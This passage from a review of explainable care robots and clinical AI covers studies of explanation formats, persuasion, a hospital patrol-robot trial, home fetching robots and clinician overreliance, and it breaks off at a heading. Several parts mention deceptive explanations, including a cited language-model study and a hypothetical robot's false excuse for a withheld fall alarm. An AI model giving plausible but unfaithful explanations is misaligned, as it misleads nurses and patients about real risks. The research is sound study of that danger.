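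In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best and accepted fewer wrong recommendations with them than with pictures (p = 0.002). They liked decision trees least and read them most slowly, but made the fewest consecutive mistakes with them. People did not reliably perform best with their favourite format. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained people also preferred sentences but understood a machine's behaviour better with decision trees.

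In the second study, with 60 people, the software learned from each person's feedback and mistakes. One version chose formats according to preference alone. Another balanced preference against performance:

chance of a format = λ × its share by preference + (1 − λ) × its share by performance

The software sets λ, the weight on the person's preference, high when it expects them to choose the right turn and low when it expects a mistake. Suppose pictures would have a 0.7 chance of being chosen on preference alone, but only 0.2 on performance alone. The chance of a picture is then 0.65 with λ at 0.9, and 0.35 with λ at 0.3. When a mistake is likely, the person is therefore more likely to get an effective format than a favourite one.

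People accepted more wrong recommendations (p = 0.02) and took longer routes when the software followed only their preferences than when it used the balanced version. They gave the preference version better feedback during the drive, but afterwards they seemed to think the balanced version had suited them better. This result and the votes for invented details in Málaga are both reasons not to train explanations on immediate approval.

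The balanced version can't be used as it is on a hospital ward, because it depends on knowing the correct turn. A robot that could detect when its decision was wrong could correct the decision instead of choosing a better format for the explanation. The study also made errors unusually easy to recognise, because wrong recommendations came with a telltale feature, such as a mention of the weather, that participants had learned to look for. In Room 102, however, the robot would give the same explanation, "a nurse was near", whether its silence was correct or dangerous.

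An explanation can help people catch a robot's error if it includes the faulty evidence. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot surveyed eight locations on each of three missions and told its human partner what it had found. One version of the robot was always correct, and another had a faulty camera and missed threats that only a camera could detect. Depending on the condition, the robot gave no explanation, stated its confidence, or reported what two or three of its sensors had detected. People working with the faulty robot made better decisions when its explanations were better. Presumably a partner who knows which sensors the robot used can work out what it might have missed.

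Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova (2021), whom Wang and colleagues cite, tested whether people could help a robot recover when it failed while picking up and moving household objects. Explanations that included the circumstances and the robot's recent actions best helped non-experts identify the failure and a remedy. Such explanations could help a nurse whose robot is blocked in a corridor. A withheld alarm is harder to deal with, because the robot's log doesn't mark it as a failure.

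People can also learn less when a machine is available to advise them. In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), 55 people had half an hour to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Some could ask a computer or the humanoid robot iCub what it would do and why, while eleven worked alone. Those who worked alone knew the most about the task in a test afterwards, but they had also caused more faults during training. Learning through such mistakes is acceptable in a simulation, but hardly with a real fall alarm. The study had no group that received advice without reasons, so the advice itself, rather than the explanations, may have held people back.

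### Persuasion and the robot's errors

In his doctoral thesis, *XAI in HRI*, Matarese (2023) examined persuasion more directly. Twenty-two people played Connect 4, a game of lining up four discs, against a computer, first alone, then with suggestions from the robot iCub, and finally with suggestions and explanations. Each explanation used an alternative board position to justify the suggested move. For half the participants, the robot chose a position from games they had already played together, and for the other half it generated a more precise one.

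Participants followed iCub's suggestions more often when the explanations drew on shared games, but the more precise explanations had no such effect. Weaker players were especially easy to persuade. This probably helped them, since people won more with iCub than alone, but the result gives no reason to think they would have resisted bad advice. Drawing on shared experience could also make a patient more willing to follow a care robot, whether or not the robot is right.

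A physical robot may add to the effect. In the power plant study, people followed iCub more often than they followed the computer when the explanations adapted to them. However, the computer group took part in Germany and the robot group in Italy, so the machine was not the only difference between them.

An explanation can also persuade people by matching what they expect to hear. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 adults in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three household robots and asked how it would explain various chores. Most answers referred to mental capacities, as in "The robot wants to look after the user's health", and such answers were more common for robots that looked more human. An explanation for Room 102 such as "I didn't want to disturb her" would match these expectations better than one that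 cited a failed software condition, but it would be false.

These experiments don't establish that explanations generally raise trust in a robot when it is wrong. Silva and colleagues show that the format of an explanation affects how often people accept wrong advice, but their study had no group without explanations. The faulty-camera experiment included such a group, and better explanations helped people decide correctly. Overreliance is a danger, as it is for clinicians who use automated advice, but it probably depends on whether the explanation exposes the weakness in a decision or merely makes it sound reasonable.

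### An experiment to separate truth from readability

None of these experiments varied the faithfulness of explanations while holding readability fixed, and perhaps no robot study has. The Connect 4 experiment comes closest, but a board from a recent game is probably both less precise and easier to understand. Research on language models is further ahead. In a 2025 paper cited in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

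The robot in Room 102 would suit such an experiment, because its rule is known. Participants could watch a simulation of the missed alarm and then receive one of three explanations:

- **Faithful:** "I stayed silent because your phone was three metres away."
- **True but incomplete:** "I stayed silent because a nurse was working nearby then."
- **False:** "I stayed silent because the room was very dark tonight."

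Each has ten words and fourteen syllables, so standard readability formulas would give all three the same score. Because these formulas are crude, a separate group should first answer questions about what each sentence means and rate how plausible and warm it sounds. If one sentence proved harder to understand or more convincing, the researchers would have to rewrite it before the main experiment.

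Participants would then predict what the robot does in four new scenes. In each, a patient is standing alone in her room and the nurse is elsewhere with her phone. The table shows what participants would probably predict if they took the explanation they were given at face value.

| Scene | What the robot does | After the faithful explanation | After the incomplete one | After the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
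| Phone next door, light on | Stays silent | Silence | Alarm (wrong) | Alarm (wrong) |
| Phone next door, light off | Stays silent | Silence | Alarm (wrong) | Silence |
| Phone far away, light on | Sounds the alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Phone far away, light off | Sounds the alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Silence (wrong) |

Wrongly expecting an alarm is the more dangerous error, because the nurse may leave the patient alone, while a nurse who wrongly expects silence makes an unnecessary trip to the room. Researchers should therefore also ask participants which rooms they would check in person, and compare those choices with their ratings of trust and satisfaction. If all three explanations received similar ratings but led to different choices, ratings alone would be a poor basis for approving a robot's explanations. A fourth group, given no explanation, would show whether a false explanation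 is worse than none.

Night nurses, family caregivers and older adults should each be a separate sample, since they bring different knowledge to the same sentence. Detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5) between two explanations would take about 64 people per explanation in each sample. Four groups and three audiences would require 768 people, so a first study might test only nurses. The researchers should tell participants the actual rule before they leave, because a nurse who still believed that only darkness silences the robot could take that belief back to a real ward.

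## Co-design and field studies in hospitals and homes

It takes a field study to find out whether nurses on a ward read a robot's explanations or ignore them, because participants in an experiment read what the researcher puts in front of them. The robot on which the Room 102 case is based went through such a study at El Carme, an intermediate-care centre in Badalona, near Barcelona. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes the whole ten-month project, which consisted of eight months of designing the robot with the staff and a two-month trial.

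### Designing the robot on the ward

In co-design, the people who will use a system help decide what it does. Gebellí and Ros think this often fails because it takes place in meeting rooms, with users who have never worked near a robot, so they brought one to the ward early. They used a TIAGo, a wheeled robot from PAL Robotics, and added a tablet, a plastic box for carrying things and a simple phone app for the staff. The robot could do almost nothing by itself, so the researchers steered it with a gamepad and triggered its messages by hand.

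For a week, the researchers followed staff around with the robot for four hours a day, at different times between nine in the morning and midnight. The staff tried deliveries, video calls with patients, remote checks on rooms and patrols. Deliveries were less useful than they had sounded, because most patients couldn't reach the robot to take anything from it, and entering a destination and waiting took longer than carrying the item. The hospital and the researchers settled on patrols. The robot would raise an alarm if it found someone on the floor, or if an especially vulnerable patient was out of bed or had their door closed. Staff wanted it to report every possible fall, and would accept false alarms if they could dismiss them easily.

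In *Co-designing Explainable Robots* (2024), Gebellí, Ros and colleagues list 37 situations in which nursing staff might not understand the robot. They gave each situation two scores from 0 to 5, one for how often it would probably occur and one for how serious the confusion would be, and used the mean to decide what to test first. In their printed example, the robot reports a fall but the person is sitting in a chair, and both scores are 3. The remedies are training beforehand and an alert that includes a picture, the reason for the alarm and a colour showing the robot's level of confidence. They considered further explanation on request unnecessary here.

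The mean can hide rare but dangerous misunderstandings. If a withheld alarm like the one in Room 102 scored 1 for frequency and 5 for seriousness, its mean would also be 3, so it would rank the same as the person in the chair. Gebellí and colleagues suggest using the higher of the two scores as an alternative. This would raise the withheld alarm to 5, but it would also give a 5 to a trivial confusion that happened every day. It would be safer to test every misunderstanding with a high score for seriousness, however rare.

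The researchers then spent a day on the ward with two phones and no robot, simulating six patrol schedules and eight alarms from their laptops. They did this four times with different staff, changing the app between rounds where they could. The staff confirmed that the picture helped them judge how urgent an alarm was. They asked for the notification to include the location, and for the robot to wait outside the room with its lights flashing. They also wanted a different sound for each type of alarm, so they would know what the robot had detected without unlocking the phone.

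These requests are mostly for facts about the alarm, not the reasoning behind it. But the picture partly explains the alarm because it shows the evidence the robot used. A nurse who sees a person in a chair knows at once that the alarm is false, and can probably tell why.

Managers were interested in explanations after the event, for instance to trace how an incident had happened, while nurses would have preferred a robot that performed better. The researchers explained the technical limits and left the choice to the hospital's hierarchy. Patients had no formal part in the design, and all 37 situations were written from the nursing staff's point of view. Gebellí and colleagues say that patients should eventually be included.

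### Seven weeks of patrols

The trial lasted ten weeks, but repairs and a holiday interrupted it for three. During the other seven, the robot was available day and night and patrolled for an average of 6.7 hours a day. It completed 641 rounds and 7,656 room checks, averaging about twelve rooms and half an hour per round. A patient who fell just after a check could lie on the floor for about half an hour before the robot returned, even if it started its next round immediately.

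| Event | Number | Real | False | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stuck | 225 | | | 27 |
| Emergency button pressed | 45 | | | 7 |
| Alarm: person on the floor | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Alarm: patient out of bed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Alarm: door closed | 68 | 28 | 40 | 1 |

Staff recorded in the app whether each alarm was real. The figures for closed doors are unreliable because some of them confused the two options early on. Staff restarted the whole system 36 times. On average, the robot got stuck and needed help once every hour and a half of patrolling.

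All fourteen fall alarms were false. Three patients did fall during the trial, but the robot was idle or in another room each time. These falls are little evidence of how well it recognises a fall, but they do show how much a patrol can miss. The robot also failed to detect a member of staff who lay down on the floor to test it. Gebellí and Ros attribute the perception problems mainly to inaccurate or missing depth measurements, and recommend a better depth camera or a 3D laser scanner.

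They nevertheless conclude that the robot performed well enough for its intended tasks, because usability ratings and staff's reported frequency of use did not decline significantly over the whole trial. That conclusion is generous, given that staff had wanted the robot to report every fall. Usability ratings did drop significantly between the introductory tutorial and the second week (p = 0.037). The comparison between the tutorial and the final week gave p = 0.084, but only seven people answered the final questionnaires, so the trial could easily have missed a real decline.

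### When staff asked for an explanation

After a nurse had dealt with an alert, the app offered a button that displayed two questions with answers, about why the alarm had gone off or how to fix the problem. Staff pressed it about one in eight times when the robot got stuck or someone used the emergency button (34 of 270), but after only one of the 87 detection alarms. Gebellí and Ros infer that people ask for explanations mainly when they have to fix something themselves. One participant said an explanation for the detection alarms would be fine, but she wasn't interested if there was none.

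The numbers could be low even if the explanations were useful, because the alert had already shown staff a picture, and someone who had freed the robot from behind a trolley five times had no reason to read the instructions again. The low numbers do suggest that the best place for an explanation is inside the alert, because few people will look for it afterwards.

Another limitation was that the button appeared only after an alert, so nobody could use it to ask why the robot had missed one of the three falls. The night nurse in Room 102 would have had no button. The software later tested on this ward's logs can accept such questions, but so far only simulated users have asked them.

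### Five patterns of use

Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part in the trial. Gebellí and Ros chose five of them to represent different experiences with the robot, based on data from the app, questionnaires and remarks staff made while filling them in.

| Pattern | Use of the robot | Opinion of it | Understanding of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic high-adopter | Set up patrols and answered alarms throughout | High, and rising | Test score and self-rating both rose |
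| Disillusioned high-adopter | Used it heavily at first | High, then much lower | High on both measures early on |
| Unconvinced mid-adopter | Used it often, apparently under pressure from management | Low from the start | High self-rating, low test score |
| Satisfied mid-adopter | Used it steadily and moderately | Good | Self-rating higher than test score |
| Non-adopter | Stepped in only when an alarm or fault required it | Saw it as less relevant to the job | Self-rating roughly matched test score |

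The satisfied user misjudged how well they understood the robot, while the person who hardly used it judged their own understanding quite well. So neither regular use nor a good opinion of a robot is evidence that someone understands it. The unconvinced user rushed through the questionnaires, which may explain their low test score.

Each pattern was seen in only one person, so it is unclear how common it is on this ward or elsewhere. More active colleagues on the non-adopter's shift set up the patrols, but one night the non-adopter had to return the robot to its base. An explanation has to work for someone with no practice, even when the ward's usage records would show months of experience with the robot.

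Use of the robot fell after patients and staff from a palliative care unit moved onto the ward midway through the trial. This was partly because the newcomers doubted that the robot had a role in palliative care, and partly because their patients had more visitors and staff around them. The disillusioned user blamed some of the decline on the move and expected to use the robot more once the other unit had left.

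### Confidence and understanding

Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots* that researchers usually test people's understanding of a robot only once, and generally don't ask how well people think they understand it. At El Carme, they repeated both a six-question test and a seven-point self-rating of understanding throughout the trial. The test included questions about what the robot does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects a standing person. They converted both results to a scale from 0 to 1.

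Self-ratings and test scores were both higher in the final week than before the tutorial (p < 0.001 and p = 0.004, respectively). The two did not differ significantly before the tutorial, but by the final week self-ratings were significantly higher than test scores (p = 0.01). With only seven people in that round, a p-value this low means that all or nearly all of them rated themselves above their test score.

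*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) examines five weeks of the deployment more closely. In areas where staff lacked information about the robot, their self-ratings rose as they had more contact with it, but their test scores did not. Gebellí and colleagues think wrong ideas persisted because the robot gave people too little feedback to correct them.

People on the ward can see what the robot does after a closed-door alarm, but not how it decides that a patient is standing. A rule that holds back an alarm is even harder to notice, because nothing happens when it operates. A nurse could work beside the robot in Room 102 for a year, grow more confident, and never discover that her phone can silence its alarm through a wall. Staff need to learn about such rules in training, because everyday use won't reveal them and they are unlikely to think to ask.

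The exact size of the gap means little, however. A self-rating of 5 out of 7 and a score of four correct answers out of six both become 0.67 on the common scale, but a person who chooses 5 isn't predicting four correct answers. The change over time is better evidence, though the comparison with the final week includes whatever people learned in the tutorial. The respondents also changed from week to week. Sixteen answered in the first round, and both averages dipped when new staff arrived from the palliative unit. Because the whole ward had the same robot and explanations, the trial can't show how much the explanations contributed to anyone's understanding.

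### Comfort from a robot that found no falls

According to the staff, many patients liked the robot and felt that it was watching over them. One patient remarked that it hadn't come by yet that morning, and only one didn't want it in the room. Patients also expected a greeting, so the researchers had the robot play a short sound before entering. Staff said the robot gave them peace of mind too. Gebellí and Ros describe this as a possible placebo effect, since the robot had detected so little.

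The comfort may be worth having, but it could do harm if a patient gets up because she believes the robot will see her, or if a nurse checks on her less often. The trial did not measure either. A faithful explanation for patients might be "The robot looks into your room now and then, but it can miss a fall, so please ring the bell." This might make the robot less comforting, but it would be more useful to a patient with a newly repaired hip than most explanations of how its camera works.

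People can also behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The staff at El Carme expected questions about the robot every week, knew the researchers personally after months of working together, and knew that the hospital's management supported the project. One said that she used the robot because they had to. Another planned to spend a weekend trying things out, apparently with the next test in mind. The usage figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a ward would use such a robot if it simply bought one, and the test scores may be higher than that ward's would be.

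Other results are more robust. The robot got stuck 225 times, which observation would not have caused. If observation affected use of the explanation button at all, it probably encouraged people to try it, so even the low number of requests may be an overestimate.

### Eight older adults and a robot that fetches things

At home, the person hearing a robot's explanation is often also waiting for it to finish a task. For *When to Explain* (2026), Love, Bermejo and colleagues first asked caregivers which task would help older adults who live at home. Together they chose finding and fetching objects. The robot, a Stretch RE2, has to search the rooms, recognise the object, grip it and bring it back, so it can fail at many points.

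Five men and three women with a mean age of 82 then tried the robot in their own homes in sheltered housing for independent older adults. Each asked it for an object five times, and the researchers arranged for it to fail twice.

| Trial | Failure | Before the task | During the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Described its plan | | Reported the outcome |
| 2 | None | Said what to expect, such as possible failures | Reported progress | Reported the outcome |
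| 3 | Could not grip the object | Confirmed the request | Reported progress | Reported the outcome |
| 4 | Could not reach its destination | Confirmed the request | | Described what it had done |
| 5 | None | Confirmed the request | | Described what it had done |

People enjoyed hearing the robot talk at first, but soon cared more about whether it could do the job. They generally wanted few, short, direct explanations. One participant told the researchers to let the robot go for the bottle, adding "don't overwhelm me any further". After the robot failed, they were interested in more detail if they could act on it. Another participant wanted to hear that an obstacle had stopped the robot from taking an orange, so that someone could go and see what it was.

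In the last trial, the researchers tried to find out how participants thought the robot made its decisions. The participants had little interest in this and preferred to tell the robot where things were. One asked whether it would be quicker to request the remote control "that's in the bedroom". Model reconciliation is meant to correct the listener's understanding of the task, but these participants knew their homes better than the robot did. Saying "I couldn't find your glasses in the kitchen" lets the listener correct the robot.

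Everyone had the trials in the same order, so the failures always came after some of the novelty had worn off. The two failures also came with different explanations. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a failure from the effects of order and wording.

### Wishes that changed

Six of the eight later joined two focus groups of three. One group favoured longer explanations, because a robot that talks about what it is doing provides a kind of company. The other wanted explanations to be as short as possible and would have preferred none, even after a failure.

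Some participants had changed their minds. The one who had asked not to be overwhelmed now liked the talking because "you have company". The one who had wanted to hear about the obstacle now objected to waiting five minutes for an explanation. The talkative group was not unanimous either, since one member thought the robot should just fetch the glass without repeating the request first.

Love and colleagues conclude that people form such preferences in a particular situation and do not just report ones they already have. In both groups, a wish for brevity accompanied a view of the robot as slow and clumsy. Some participants thought it would suit people with limited mobility better than themselves, and some felt detached because it fetched standard objects instead of their own belongings. The setting may also matter, because a visitor at home asks about the errand that has just ended, while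 a focus group is more likely to discuss life with a robot in general. One persuasive speaker can also sway the others in a group of three.

Two clear changes of mind among eight people are enough to refute the assumption that everyone has a fixed preference, but a study this small can't show how common such changes are. Even if the eight had been a random sample rather than volunteers, a need that none of them mentioned could still affect up to 31% of the population (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

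### What a learning system would make of this

Software that learns preferences often treats each reaction as an imprecise measurement of one fixed wish, so more reactions should give a better estimate. If the wish depends on the situation, more data only gives a more precise average of different wishes. Suppose a woman wants a ten-word explanation while she is waiting for her glasses and a sixty-word one in the evening, when she would like to talk. If both situations are equally common, the software will settle on 35 words, which is too long while she is waiting and too short in the evening.

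Giving recent reactions more weight solves a different problem. A common rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest choice − old estimate)

where α sets how fast the software changes its mind. Let 0 stand for a short explanation and 1 for a long one. If the woman has chosen short twenty times and then switches to long for good, software with α = 0.2 will favour long explanations after four more choices. Software that averages all her choices equally will need 21. But fast learning also overreacts to one bad morning, and it doesn't help someone who wants different things at breakfast and in the evening.

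It would be better to record the situation along with the reaction, including whether the person was waiting, whether the task had failed and who else was in the room. But separating reactions by situation leaves fewer to learn from in each, and a household robot may explain itself only a few times a day. The software can also learn the wrong thing from a reaction. A person annoyed by a slow robot may rate its explanation poorly, which would train the software to explain less. A later, faster model using the same training would also explain less, even though the original reason no longer applied.

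A sensible default might need no learning. The robot could stay quiet when things go well and, after a failure, explain in one sentence the cause and what the person can do about it. Anyone who wanted more, for information or for company, could ask. This would fit most of what people said at home without imposing either focus group's wishes on the other.

Some information shouldn't depend on a person's preferences. If a resident never wants explanations, the robot can reasonably skip explaining why it dropped a cup, but it should still tell her if it has failed to bring her heart tablets. Learned preferences are safer for deciding the length and timing of an explanation than for deciding whether to tell someone about a danger.

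### Questions other than "why"

Visitors at El Carme often asked, usually as a joke, whether the robot cleaned floors or delivered food. They wanted to know what it was for, which is a more basic question than why it took a particular action.

Lennart Wachowiak and colleagues collected such questions in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025). They showed 100 people recruited online 15 videos and seven written descriptions of household robots at work, and asked what they would want to ask the robot. The dataset contains 1,893 questions in twelve categories. The largest category, with 22.5% of the questions, is about details of how the robot carries out its task. Another 12.7% are about what the robot can do, and 11.3% are about how well it performed. People who considered themselves novices in robotics were more likely to ask for simple facts, such as what the robot had done.

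Participants asked less often how a robot would handle a difficult situation or ensure it acted correctly, but they ranked these questions as the most important for a robot to be able to answer. A designer who prepared answers only to the most frequent questions would therefore miss some of the questions people care about most.

Such questions also need different software. The robot can answer "What did you do last night?" from a causal log, but to answer "Would you call someone if I got up while the nurse was next door?" it would have to apply its alarm rule to an imagined scene. If a nurse had asked the second question on the robot's first day and received a faithful answer, the hospital could have corrected the rule before anyone fell in Room 102.

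The people in this dataset were looking at robots on a screen rather than living with one, so their questions are probably closest to a new user's. After two months with a robot on a ward, people may well ask "How do I get it moving again?" more often, as the requests at El Carme suggest.

### What each audience has said it wants

The table below lists what different groups have said they want from a care robot's explanations. An empty cell means that none of the named studies asked that group.

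| Audience | What they want to know | When and in what form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other clinicians | Information they can act on; sometimes detailed monitoring data | | Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, from a review of other work |
| Nurses and nursing assistants on a ward | What the robot detected and where; how to fix it when it fails | With the alarm, as a picture and a distinct sound | Gebellí and Ros; *Co-designing Explainable Robots* |
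| Hospital managers | How an incident happened | Afterwards | *Co-designing Explainable Robots* |
| Paid caregivers in private homes | | | |
| Family caregivers | Reassurance, without a loss of privacy | | Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, from a review of other work |
| Hospital patients | | | |
| Older adults living independently | Why a task failed and what they can do about it | Briefly, when asked at home; later either at greater length or not at all | Love and colleagues |
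| People with dementia | | | |

We can't conclude from the table that nurses prefer pictures and older adults prefer words, because the two groups judged different robots and the older adults weren't offered a picture of the obstacle. The nurses judged a patrol robot that interrupted their work, while the older adults judged a robot that fetched things for them. To find out whether preferences differ by audience, researchers would have to give several audiences the same robot, the same event and the same choice of explanations.

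A geriatrician helped plan the robot at El Carme, but the published accounts don't report what the geriatrician wanted it to explain. The caregivers in the home study helped choose the robot's task, but *When to Explain* does not report what they themselves would want to hear when it failed. The patients at El Carme had the robot in their bedrooms, but the accounts mention them only in comments from staff.

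People with dementia are the hardest group to ask, and an end-of-week questionnaire would be of little use to someone who doesn't remember the robot's visit. Researchers could instead offer a choice while the robot is still in the room, with a familiar carer present, and repeat it on other days. They could also observe whether a person stays seated, becomes distressed or asks the same question again after hearing a particular explanation. If a person's wishes vary from day to day, that would not be a reason to disregard them, since the wishes of independent residents in their eighties varied too.

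## Experiments with clinicians and patients using automated medical advice

None of the robot studies described so far measured whether an explanation changed what a doctor or therapist did. Researchers have often tested this with software that suggests diagnoses. They can show hundreds of clinicians the same cases on a screen, deliberately make the advice right or wrong, and compare the clinicians' answers with the correct ones. These experiments are the best evidence on how clinicians use explanations, although they test software that only gives advice, while a care robot also acts.

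### Therapists and surgeons who work with robots

Direct evidence is most likely to come from rehabilitation and surgery, where clinicians already work beside robots. In *From Dyad to Triad*, three stroke survivors and three relatives who cared for them tried an arm exoskeleton that responds to brain signals. Two of the survivors had aphasia, a language impairment. The group then watched seven short films about a patient called Sunita and said what information would help her. In one film, her doctor reports good progress but the machine scores her at 58 out of 100.

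The survivors wanted different things. One preferred a short report and another wanted a result for every exercise. Two wanted the machine to tell them how to correct a mistake, while the third preferred to hear it from family. One of the two clinicians who led the sessions summed up the group as wanting a full report, although a participant had twice asked for a short one. The other realised that patients might be siding with Sunita's doctor because there was a doctor in the room. A hospital that asks its clinicians what patients want to know could easily get the clinicians' own preferences instead. But the films deliberately left out any explanation from the machine, so nobody could use one, and the clinicians were there to ask questions rather than answer them.

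Two related studies leave open whether explaining a robot's decisions helps people supervise it. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, 2020) reports that seven therapists trusted software more when they could check their own assessment of a patient's exercises against its measurements, but the software was not connected to a robot. *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (2024) describes a robot that uses a language model to decide how to suction blood during surgery. People who watched videos of the robot judged how human-like its behaviour looked.

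*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes software that grades surgeons' technique and explains its grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its explanations of needle-handling grades scored about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. Explanations from the same software, with the same wording, can therefore be less reliable for some members of a profession than for others. These scores don't show whether better explanations would have changed how anyone operated.

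### A heat map that exposed the fault

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased advice. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some cases, they also saw an AI model's rating. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also got an explanation and 231 did not. The explanation was a heat map, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

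Some of the models were reasonably accurate, while the researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without advice, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points. Most of the figures come from Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and the figure for biased advice with a heat map comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

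| Advice | Without a heat map | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| From a biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to biased advice, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the maps did not mitigate the harm. Yet when a model was using age as a shortcut, the map could reveal this by highlighting areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that they stood for age, and know that a model can learn such a shortcut. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased.

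So an explanation can be faithful enough to reveal an error and still fail because its audience cannot interpret it. In the robot experiment with the faulty camera, people did benefit from hearing which sensors had detected what. Presumably people can more easily tell what a broken camera might miss than what a warm-colored patch on a rib means.

### Later trials and reviews

Later research has mostly confirmed that explanations do little to protect clinicians from bad advice, but findings on whether they help when the advice is good are more mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations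 led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. These counts weight small and large studies equally, so they can't give the size of the average effect.

One of the better results comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the software's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also explained them. The effect was small (d = 0.29) and varied between dermatologists. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Some of the declines are probably due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at the average would not know to check whether the others were real.

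*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table covers only studies that explicitly measured the outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
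| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The studies often measured understanding by asking clinicians to rate how clear the explanation was. The figure for decisions is probably too favourable as well. Ud Din and colleagues count as positive a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with the AI's predictions and explanations. But the surgeons reached 87.7% with the predictions alone, and the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant. The study therefore provides good evidence that the AI helped, but hardly any that the explanations did. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them all as having a high risk of bias.

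The few safety tests are the most relevant to care robots. In one, researchers chose cases where the AI was wrong, and clinicians went along with it in 86% of them. In another, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered accuracy. Both positive results came from designs that made it harder to simply agree with the AI. One deliberately added friction, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which set out the case for rival answers as lawyers would in court.

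*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an older experiment with 199 people, reported a similar result. It tested three designs that forced people to think before accepting a suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who classified tissue samples for invented diseases adopted less of a biased system's error if they had been told that the system could be wrong.

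Many studies don't include wrong advice, so they can't show the harm an explanation could do by making such advice convincing. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, used only cases where the advice was correct. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement, including a persuasive explanation with no real content. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a convincing explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust in the system.

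### From heat maps to sentences

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might explain a model better than an image. This was reasonable, since a sentence such as "the model relied on the patient's age" is easy to understand. But *Fool Me Once?* (2024) later found that text explanations led to severe overreliance in a simulated clinical setting, though they could help when combined with images. The usefulness of explanations depended strongly on whether they were good when the advice was right and poor when it was wrong, but a fluent writer, human or machine, can make an explanation sound good in either case.

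*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how citations, one kind of explanation, affected physicians' use of a language model's advice. With the advice, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one.

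Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Call this share q, and ignore cases in which both are wrong. A supporting citation adds 43 percentage points to the chance of a correct final answer when the model is right, and takes away 57 when it is wrong. It helps overall only if

0.43 × q > 0.57 × (1 − q), which means q > 0.57

If a model is right in four out of five disagreements with doctors, citations would therefore do more good than harm, but the harm would fall on patients whose doctors had been right. The figures also rely on physicians' judgements of which citations supported the advice, not on random assignment, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

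Physicians deferred less readily to AI in at least one study. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of explanation with 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. According to Digital Health Insights, physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own clinical judgement. Their diagnoses improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model explained the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations apparently did physicians little harm and had no measurable benefit over the prediction alone.

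### What clinicians ask for

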